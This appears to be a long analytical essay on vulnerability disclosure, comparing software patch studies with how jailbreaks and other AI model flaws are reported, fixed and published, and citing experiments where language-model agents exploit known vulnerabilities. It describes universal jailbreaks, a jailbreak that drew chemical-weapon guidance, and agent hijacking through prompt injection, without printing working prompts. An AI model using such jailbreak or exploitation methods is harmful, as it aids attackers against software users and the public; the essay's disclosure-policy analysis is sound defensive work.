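Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied real companies instead of decoys. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms (described in their LSE Business Review article) to compare fully disclosed vulnerabilities with ones whose finders had first told only the vendor or security companies. Under full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and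 Volume* (2013), reported slightly fewer attacks in total under full disclosure.

These results fit together because attacks under full disclosure also ended sooner. The invented example below has 100 attacks under each policy.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 20 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Limited disclosure | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

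The number of firms attacked can rise without changing the total number of attacks if each firm is attacked fewer times. For example, 25 firms attacked four times each and 50 firms attacked twice each both add up to 100 attacks.

Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure makes firms adopt countermeasures sooner, so attackers give up and move on sooner. They did not observe the countermeasures, but the explanation fits the pattern. They also decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

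However, the same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. An alert records only an attempt, and an attempt in the first week is more likely to hit an unprotected firm than one in the fifth. Full disclosure could therefore cause more break-ins with the same number of attempts. It may also shift harm towards organizations that are slow to react. Mitra and Ransbotham raise this concern about weaker and poorer groups generally.

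The effect of full disclosure was larger in periods when researchers reported many vulnerabilities at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may concentrate on those periods because security staff are overloaded. If so, the harm from publishing a weakness depends partly on how many others are published in the same month.

### Whether disclosure speeds up the vendor

The protected-period model predicted that the threat of disclosure would make vendors patch sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability data. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

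The journal version, which has a slightly different title, states the first result more precisely. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) report that disclosure raises the instantaneous probability of a patch by nearly two and a half times. This is the chance that a vendor who has not yet released a patch will do so at that moment. The two versions agree, because an increase of 137% means 2.37 times the original chance. If the daily chance were constant, a saving of 29 days would mean that the average wait fell from about 50 days to about 21.

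They repeated the analysis on another public dataset with consistent results. Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities and to ones that CERT/CC handled, and open-source projects patched faster than commercial vendors. (Other economists have found that disclosure can lower a vendor's share price, which would give it a further reason to hurry.)

In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones re-analysed data from this research covering 2001 to 2003. A simple comparison suggested the opposite result, with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities staying unpatched longer than privately reported ones. Jones suspected that finders report the most dangerous weaknesses privately and that vendors fix those first. He then fitted a model that accounted for severity and concluded that private disclosure delayed patches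 by 35%, or by 63% in a later version.

Jones's model supports disclosure less than it appears to. He used a Cox model, which here estimates the rate at which patches arrive. On the usual reading, his positive result means that patches arrived faster after private reports, which agrees with his plain comparison but contradicts his conclusion. The effect also changes from year to year. For vulnerabilities of average severity, his figures imply that vendors patched privately reported ones at 2.8 times the rate of publicly reported ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Jones describes part of the calculation as hand waving and the fit as very poor.

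The journal article remains the better evidence because it models the process in more detail and checks a second dataset. But Jones's simple comparison shows how much the answer depends on separating the effect of disclosure from the effect of which kinds of weakness people choose to disclose.

### Exploit code released before the patch

Later research separates announcing a vulnerability from publishing code that exploits it, a distinction close to the one between methods and working attacks. Kenna Security, which sells tools that help companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, commissioned the research and supplied much of the data. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that works with security vendors, did the analysis. Kenna had an interest in showing that companies need to watch for exploit code, so its choice of data and comparisons deserves some caution.

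Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) covers 473 vulnerabilities that attackers went on to exploit, out of more than 18,000 published in 2019. By the date of publication, over 80% of the 473 had patches available, and more than half had exploit code available. Companies had fixed half of the affected machines about a month after the patch, while attackers needed about two and a half months to reach half of their peak spread. Even so, Cyentia calculated that attackers had the momentum in about nine of the 15 months studied. When exploit code preceded the patch, exploitation began 47 days earlier on average, and attackers had the momentum for 12 of the 15 months.

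Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* noted that early exploit code might distort this comparison by helping security companies detect attacks sooner without making attackers start sooner. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* tested this idea on a larger set of almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2020, using scan data from nearly 500 organizations. When exploit code came first, detection signatures arrived more slowly, so earlier detection is a poor explanation. The average shift in exploitation grew to 98 days, although Kenna warns that this number rises with the length of time examined.

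Customers did not respond faster either. Vulnerabilities with exploit code before the patch took 63 days to fix on average, compared with 53 days for the others. This is consistent with the finding that disclosure hurries vendors, because the 63 days include the time customers took to install the patch. A vendor may release a patch quickly and its customers may still install it late.

Kenna goes too far in saying that it ruled out every other explanation and that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders. The two groups contain different vulnerabilities. One that is hard to patch leaves more time for someone to publish exploit code first, and it would then look slow to fix even if the code had no effect. The direction of the result is still believable, especially since the shift in attack dates is so large.

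The same data also show that attackers often manage without public code. They exploited about 3.7% of the vulnerabilities, and only 1.3% of all vulnerabilities were both exploited and had public exploit code. So for roughly two thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities, Kenna knew of no public code, and attackers had presumably written or obtained their own. But attackers exploited 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code and about 2.6% of the rest, and among exploited vulnerabilities, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much activity. Some of that difference must come from researchers and criminals both choosing important targets.

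### How quickly attackers move now

Google's threat researchers measure the average time from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released.

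An average like this can mislead. If attackers exploit one vulnerability 97 days before its patch and nine others three days after, the average is −7 days, even though nine out of ten attacks came after the patch. SafeBreach (2026), which sells security testing, quotes a more useful figure from the research firm VulnCheck: 29% of the vulnerabilities on its 2025 list of exploited ones were attacked on or before the day of publication. Publication can't have caused those attacks, but it might have caused the attacks on the other 71%.

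Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures how long the American cybersecurity agency CISA takes to add a newly published vulnerability to its catalogue of exploited ones. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the average from 61.0 days to 28.5. Faster processing at CISA would also shorten these times, so the drop is weaker evidence of faster attacks than it seems. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed, high-severity vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before, but that was only 0.8% of those disclosed.

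Rapid7, which sells protection against such attacks, attributes the acceleration to AI and automation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Kutscher (2026), in Google's *M-Trends 2026*, is more cautious, saying that attackers were using AI tools but that his company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Google's average time to exploit had also reached zero by 2024. AI may well explain what happened in 2026, but most of the earlier decline probably has other causes.

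### AI tools and the 90-day delay

For years, the usual period between telling a vendor and telling the public was 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, popularized this period. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, customers had another 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details.

The delay is useful only if few other people find the same weakness and attackers take a while to turn a patch into an exploit. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes cases from 2026 in which neither was true. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. With a language model's help, he also turned a set of published patches into a working exploit in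 30 minutes, a job that used to take experienced engineers days. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions. Other people had independently found the same class of weakness and broke the embargo within hours, before any distribution had a patch. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

These cases show that a secret can become public even when everyone who knows about it behaves well. They are striking cases chosen by one experienced analyst, so they don't show how long a typical exploit takes.

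Attackers may sometimes need very little information to find a vulnerability. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found one before the public patch from only a rough idea of what it concerned. In the worked example, publishing a score about an unfixable weakness became harmful once more than 5% of attackers could use it. AI agents could raise that share, although a rough description of a bug is more specific than a score. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would begin releasing a small amount of information early, naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a vulnerability but withholding the technical details.

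In November 2026, Project Zero began publishing bugs 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, with a few exceptions. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days allowed under the old policy only give users a false sense of secrecy. The table applies the new rules to two patch dates that Project Zero used to explain its old policy.

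| Patch released | Details public under the old policy | Under the 90-day rule | Under the 60-day rule | Under the 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, 23 days before the patch | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

The figures in the last column hold only if vendors keep to their old pace, which the new rule is meant to change. Project Zero is introducing the rule gradually because an immediate change would expose users while vendors improved their processes. Vendors also told the team that very short deadlines might lead them to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones, or to give up on deadlines they couldn't meet.

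Anthropic, whose models also find vulnerabilities in other people's software, announced a similar change three days later. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's 90-day period to 30 days for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, starting in January 2027. The company says different finders are increasingly discovering the same bugs. This strengthens the case for a short protected period. In the earlier example, if rediscovery raised the weekly losses caused by a secret weakness from $1 million to $4 million, the best date for the patch would move from week 8 to week 4.

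After a patch is released, Anthropic will still wait 30 days before sharing full technical details, while Project Zero no longer allows any extra time for users to install it. Anthropic also allows longer for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Some of the severe vulnerabilities Anthropic has reported are still not public, though the old 90-day deadline has passed, so even that deadline was hard to apply.

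Opinions differ on whether software makers can keep up. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to burn out and give up. The article also cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team, Project Zero, reported to them that year in less than 30 days, except one, which took 31. That is encouraging, but Project Zero writes unusually good reports, and a fix in the project's code doesn't protect users until they install it.

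### Which findings need a patch

Mitra and Ransbotham's equal totals depend heavily on countermeasures. If nobody in the invented example could stop the attacks, and they rose to 30 a week and stayed there, there would be 200 attacks after seven weeks under full disclosure and 140 under limited disclosure. The extra 60 come from the earlier start, and nothing later offsets them. The countermeasure can be a patch from the vendor, but a firm can also block the attack at its own firewall or switch off the vulnerable feature.

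The finding that disclosure more than doubles the rate of patching applies only when a fix exists, as the protected-period model implies.

Other findings don't depend on a patch. Some attackers knew about vulnerabilities while they were secret, attacks increased after publication even without a patch, AI tools led several people to the same bug, and early exploit code was linked to early attacks. These findings are mostly about attackers, while much of the measured benefit to defenders depends on a fix. Applying the software results to a weakness that nobody can repair would therefore make publication look safer than it is.

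Hosted AI models should avoid one of the harms, though, the rise in attacks after a software patch. When a developer changes a filter on its own servers, attackers have no patch to study and can't look for customers who haven't installed it.

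## Why model flaws are hard to patch and how disclosure practice differs

Weaknesses in a language model are harder to remove than those in ordinary software, and their removal is harder to confirm. Following an ordinary bug and a jailbreak from discovery to repair helps show why.

### A bug and a flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a customer of an online shop sees a stranger's invoice whenever she changes the invoice number in a web address. A programmer finds the function that fetches invoices, sees that it never checks who is asking, and adds the check. He also writes an automatic test that requests somebody else's invoice. On any computer, the test fails with the old code and passes with the new. Shops that install the patch no longer have the bug, and honest customers don't notice any difference.

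Suppose a hosted chatbot refuses a dangerous chemistry question, but answers in 5% of attempts when the user rephrases it in a particular way. The answer comes from billions of parameters, numbers that training adjusted together, rather than from a faulty line of code. The model uses the same parameters for harmless chemistry questions. Cattell and colleagues note that to fix this kind of flaw, the developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose.

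The developer first has to reproduce the problem. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the developer could easily reject a valid report. It would take 45 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the jailbreak work at least once. The model may also have changed since the finder used it, and hosted services often don't show users which version they have. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

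Checking the repair takes even more attempts. If the developer tries the jailbreak 100 times after the repair and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since a jailbreak that works 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of getting an answer. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and that would cover only one wording of the jailbreak.

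After a developer blocks one jailbreak, other wordings may still work. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for jailbreaks, cite research by one of the two in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). The research found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Each jailbreak was "universal", meaning it worked across a wide variety of harmful requests. Suppose an attacker can use or leave out each of ten techniques, which gives 1,023 combinations. A filter that recognizes one exact combination leaves 1,022 others, and a filter that catches every input containing one particular technique still leaves 511. Most of these may fail, but the attacker needs only one that works.

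Cattell and colleagues warn that a flaw fixed in one version of a model may also return in the next, and they want developers to keep the evidence from each report and repeat the test periodically. Software bugs sometimes return too, but the programmer's invoice test would catch a returning bug immediately. Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better than older ones. OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.2 had become worse at this in some respects.

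Finally, the repair may make the product worse by blocking harmless questions. Suppose users send a million chemistry questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that blocks 80% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones stops 80 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Tightening it to block 95% and 5% stops 15 more dangerous questions and about 40,000 more harmless ones. SecureBio found a similar pattern in its biology tests, where GPT-6 Astra refused more of both kinds of question than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models differ in more than their filters.

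### How quickly developers can repair a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can still act fast, because a filter change on its own servers can reach every customer within hours. It can also switch off a feature while it works on a better fix.

In the best-documented case, from 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and its attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day of receiving the report.

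That is far faster than the weeks software vendors usually took in the older studies, but the case is weak evidence about model flaws. Blocking any necessary step stops an attack with several steps, so OpenAI could have stopped this one by patching the ordinary vulnerabilities, even if the model remained just as easy to hijack. Companies also have more reason to publicize a one-day repair than a six-month one.

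CAISI did this work with the UK's AISI, and the two institutes also tested Anthropic's systems. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says the testing led to concrete security improvements at both companies. UK AISI says its specialists work closely with developers to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. These statements support the claim that private testing leads to repairs, but "improvements" could range from removing a bug to making a filter slightly better.

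Developers and researchers disagree about how easily jailbreaks can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google has said that such issues require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both may be right, because blocking a known jailbreak and its close relatives takes much less work than making a model resist jailbreaks in general. Whether a particular jailbreak can be blocked matters more to someone deciding whether to publish it, while general resistance matters more to a buyer choosing a model for the next two years.

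Proofpoint's email filter is an older example of a limited repair. Outsiders could use the scores it returned to train a copy of the model, then use the copy to look for messages that would get through. As Cattell and colleagues describe it, the mitigation involved restricting the information outsiders could obtain, which didn't require making the model better at recognizing bad email.

Fixing a flaw also depends on somebody reading the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave's organization has better contacts, but it says developers dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. There is little public information about how quickly developers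 usually respond. A government institute may therefore get a flaw fixed in a day, while an independent researcher with an equally serious finding may not get an answer.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model has no central server for the developer to update. The developer can release a better version, but copies of the old one keep working, and an attacker has no reason to replace his. A published jailbreak may last a day on a hosted model, but on a downloaded copy it lasts for as long as the model is worth misusing. But an attacker with the parameters can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the jailbreak may save him less work than it first appears.

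Businesses that build on open-weight models can still protect their own customers by adding filters around the model or switching to a newer version. Disclosure helps them do this if they know which model their product contains. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes that vendors may embed AI models as opaque objects that are hard to examine. Updating can also be difficult when a system depends on one version of another supplier's model. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread when one firm adapts another's model.

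Publishing a working attack on an open-weight model does lasting harm, while the benefit depends on many separate businesses noticing and acting. A warning that an older version resists jailbreaks poorly, without the attack itself, would give those businesses most of the information they need.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw, and as fixed

CERT/CC says it is not always clear what people expect of AI disclosure policies, or what "fixing" an AI vulnerability might mean. According to its guide, AI cases are hard to handle partly because outsiders may see only a model's inputs and outputs, the usual security tools work poorly, and new vendors are often unprepared to receive reports. CERT/CC's parent, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, created a dedicated AI security incident response team in 2023, and two of the team's leaders presented their lessons at a security conference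 after a little over six months (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, 2024).

The shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each software vulnerability a number so that customers can look it up. In 2021, the Software Engineering Institute asked in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* what would happen if machine-learning flaws got numbers too, but few have. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* covers about 128,000 entries and classifies only 0.52% of them, or roughly 670, as attacks on AI itself and another 1.05% as traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. Flaws in services that run on the vendor's own servers seldom get CVE numbers, so these small shares don't mean that model flaws are rare.

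Cattell and colleagues propose judging flaws against the developer's own model card. The card would define the model's intent (its purpose and expected performance) and its scope, including known problems the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year. In one of their examples, the card for a malware detector lists a maximum miss rate of one malicious file in ten. A customer who submits 50 missed files has not shown a flaw, because a detector within that limit could miss 100 out of 1,000 malicious files. A customer who shows that it missed 200 out of 1,000 chosen at random has found one.

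Under their process, the finder submits sample inputs and outputs, and the developer checks whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the behaviour contradicts the card. The developer may also reject a report because the samples are biased. The finder can then appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential company data that the finder can't see. In conventional disclosure, a rejected finder can do little except go public. An appeal would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because publishing them may also help attackers.

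A developer could abuse exclusions by declaring every embarrassing problem out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a widespread use of the model into scope even if the developer hadn't planned for it. Exclusions can also help buyers. Cattell and colleagues give a sample statement in which a developer admits that an image model is vulnerable to manipulated pictures and warns against using it for sensitive applications. This tells buyers about an unfixed weakness without supplying an attack.

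The proposal's designer acknowledges in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a page about a public red-teaming event, that the proposal is mostly untested, and says the event was trying out parts of the process. A panel would also be slower than a filter change, so it suits disputes about bias or reliability better than a jailbreak that people are already using.

### When several developers share a flaw

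A universal jailbreak may work on models from several developers, each of which must protect its own, whereas a bug in one vendor's code is that vendor's responsibility. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both companies' models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an information-sharing agreement, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for public figures on how much members use it.

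Telling every affected developer also creates problems, because any of them may miss the deadline or leak the report. Suppose ten developers share a flaw, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 30 days. If their chances are independent, the chance that all ten finish on time is only 11%. If each also has a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. The finder has to choose between waiting for the slowest company and publishing while some models remain exposed. Waiting may not be possible, as in the Linux case, where an embargo collapsed within hours.

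In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and 33 co-authors called for shared arrangements for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), asks developers to invest in legal and practical protection for outside researchers, standard reports, and a way to coordinate disclosure. Myers, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that the team planned a prototype website and was discussing a pilot of a Disclosure Coordination Center. The website was released in 2026 as FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI).

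Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. Several of the companies' forms covered only conventional vulnerabilities. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Only two forms asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, even though organizations that receive reports said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

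FLARE-AI accepts reports of all kinds of flaws and incidents. A reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions appear next. Six fields are required, and a detailed report has up to 30. The website then produces a file in a standard format that other organizations' software can read, and suggests where to send it. The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone.

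The third question is there because possessing such material can be a crime, even when it is kept as evidence. The website gives these reporters guidance on contacting the right authorities and doesn't let them submit the report in the usual way. Few of the 12 existing systems offered any guidance for such cases.

According to Carnegie Mellon University, a body that receives a FLARE-AI report can either deal with the flaw itself or coordinate the response among the affected vendors. The body would then take over much of the work that finders now do alone. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes the system as still a demonstration, which delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Testers filed reports about real flaws and their comments improved the form, but Longpre and colleagues had not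 yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

They also recognize that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so they do not store reports on the website. But the recipients will still store them, so sending a report to ten organizations creates ten places from which it could leak. Sending a report only to developers whose models fail the same test would limit this risk, although somebody would have to run the test first.

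### What reporting programmes accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay people for valid reports. Only 18% of the 264 vendors mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of problem.

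| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security breaches or threaten their own intellectual property. The numbers for each type of problem are small, and most vendors said nothing about these types, so the table describes the most explicit policies, not the whole industry.

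Vendors' reasons for excluding problems match the difficulties of fixing them. Five vendors excluded problems that they couldn't reproduce reliably. Two, including OpenAI, excluded some because they "cannot be fixed directly". Google said that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be infeasible and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The second reason makes sense if the concern is theft from other customers, but much less sense if the user wants help with a weapon, because the victims are then outside the session.

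Programmes that paid for AI problems often treated them as ordinary bugs. Of 33 bounties with public prices, 20 used the same pay scale for both. Nine paid more for AI problems than for most traditional bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks that got a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and could not publish without permission. Anthropic's terms covered "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", so the restriction applied even after the danger it was meant to prevent had passed. OpenAI's terms covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

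These agreements are much stricter than the usual terms for software bugs. OpenAI asks people who report ordinary vulnerabilities not to publicize them while it works on a fix, and aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It directs AI safety issues to separate channels. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits OpenAI to a published policy for reporting bugs it finds in other people's software. Researchers who submit jailbreaks of OpenAI's own models to its bounty have much less freedom than either policy allows.

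Anthropic runs a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get cybersecurity help from Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with the company, and tell other developers whose models are affected. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic set it up after concern over the model's cyber abilities reportedly led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic and several other companies have also published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which should make it harder for a developer to dismiss a serious report as minor.

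Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a particular bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI directed model problems to an email address that Barton-Cooper had written to without getting a reply.

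Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a professional interest in freer publication and better treatment of outside testers, but their objections are based largely on the companies' own terms. They also suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, since a record of a known flaw could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, though SpaceXAI could just as easily have been silent because it had too few staff to handle reports.

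Strict terms may also push researchers away from official channels, and an NDA can't keep a jailbreak secret if the person who found it won't sign. Some researchers prefer to post jailbreaks on social media, and Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could encourage people to sell them.

Regulation may at least increase the number of reporting channels. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* describes ETSI EN 304 223, which requires organizations that follow it to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The standard is not legally binding by itself, and HackerOne sells services for running disclosure programmes. A company could also publish a policy that excludes jailbreaks, as several already do.

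### When a deadline makes sense

A disclosure deadline is easiest to justify when the finder can test whether the developer has fixed the problem. In 2023, Google researchers found an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published after the standard 90 days. For a jailbreak, the finder and developer should agree at the start on what would count as fixed. For example, they might require that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeed, including reworded ones, and that the model not refuse noticeably more harmless requests. Without such a standard, the developer can block one prompt and declare the problem fixed, or the finder can keep rewording the prompt and claim that nothing has improved.

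If no fix is in sight, publishing everything at a deadline only exposes customers, but permanent silence would leave buyers thinking the model is safer than it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a better arrangement, in which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw.

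This approach keeps much of the pressure that made software vendors patch faster. A developer would still not want the public to learn that it had left a serious jailbreak open for three months. Attackers might learn roughly how the jailbreak works, but would get nothing to copy. The deadline could also vary with the repair. A few days may be enough to add a filter to a hosted model, while retraining takes longer. Developers can't repair open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, however long the deadline is.

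*Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes a serious case for publishing more. It recommends that disclosures of machine-learning vulnerabilities do more to inform users and include working demonstrations. Software users can often check a version number to see whether they are vulnerable. Machine-learning systems are more likely to be tailored to each user, so a business may have to try the attack on its own system to see whether it works. This is a good reason to give working attacks to businesses that need to run such tests, but a much weaker reason to post them publicly, especially when most readers have no system to protect.

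### Computer security and biosecurity

People who study dangerous biology have long dealt with weaknesses that nobody can patch. In his blog post *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (jefftk, 2023), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, lists habits that are good in computer security but would be bad in biosecurity. One is explaining in detail how you found a vulnerability, so that others can learn to find similar ones, and going public after perhaps 90 days. Another is trying to break any new system you are given and then building a demonstration that breaks it faster.

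These habits suit software, where vendors, programmers and users can all act on what they learn. No one can send out an update for the human body, and protection against a new disease may take a long time and a lot of money to develop. Meanwhile, one person who misuses a discovery could harm a huge number of others. A researcher who publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous can't count on any of the responses that make software disclosure worthwhile.

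Jailbreaks fall somewhere between the two. A developer may be able to block a jailbreak in a day, like a software bug, but can't take back the information people have already obtained with it. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak on Monday, the developer blocks it on Tuesday, and 200 people use it in between. If they asked for ways to attack a particular program, its maker can still make the answers useless by patching the program. If they obtained real help with a biological weapon, they still have the copies they saved after the jailbreak is blocked. How cautious to be about disclosing a jailbreak therefore depends on what it unlocks as well as how quickly the developer can block it.

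This may be one reason Anthropic treats cyber and biological jailbreaks differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, and the timing supports them. Even after a fix, a reworded prompt might work again and the outputs would remain dangerous. Biosecurity would therefore justify keeping the prompts and outputs secret, but not making a researcher seek permission before warning another developer whose model has the same flaw.

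## Experiments and observations: what attackers of AI models gain from published detail

Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people only if attackers would have had trouble finding it themselves. In the formula g = u × (1 − d), *g* is what an attacker gains from a published detail, *u* reflects whether he can use it, and *d* reflects whether he would have had it anyway. Researchers have measured both *u* and *d* for AI, though rarely in the same study.

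### An AI agent with and without a published description

The clearest experiment used an AI model to attack ordinary software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 real vulnerabilities, nearly all from the CVE catalogue, and set up the affected programs in a sandbox. They tested an agent based on GPT-4 with the published description of each vulnerability, then without it. Many such descriptions explain what is wrong without giving steps for exploiting it, so they are closer to methods than to working attacks.

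The agent exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) in at least one of five tries when it had the description, and one (7%) when it didn't. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 62% to 96% with the description and from 1% to 30% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so the description clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The agent without descriptions identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases but exploited only one of them. This suggests that the descriptions helped by providing details as well as by hinting where to look. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models failed every time, even with the description. For these weaker attackers, *u* was zero and publication did not help, as the "Goldilocks zone" would predict.

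The benefit to attackers also depends on the target. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), an agent exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities on test websites without any description of the vulnerabilities. Those sites were much simpler than the real programs in the later experiment.

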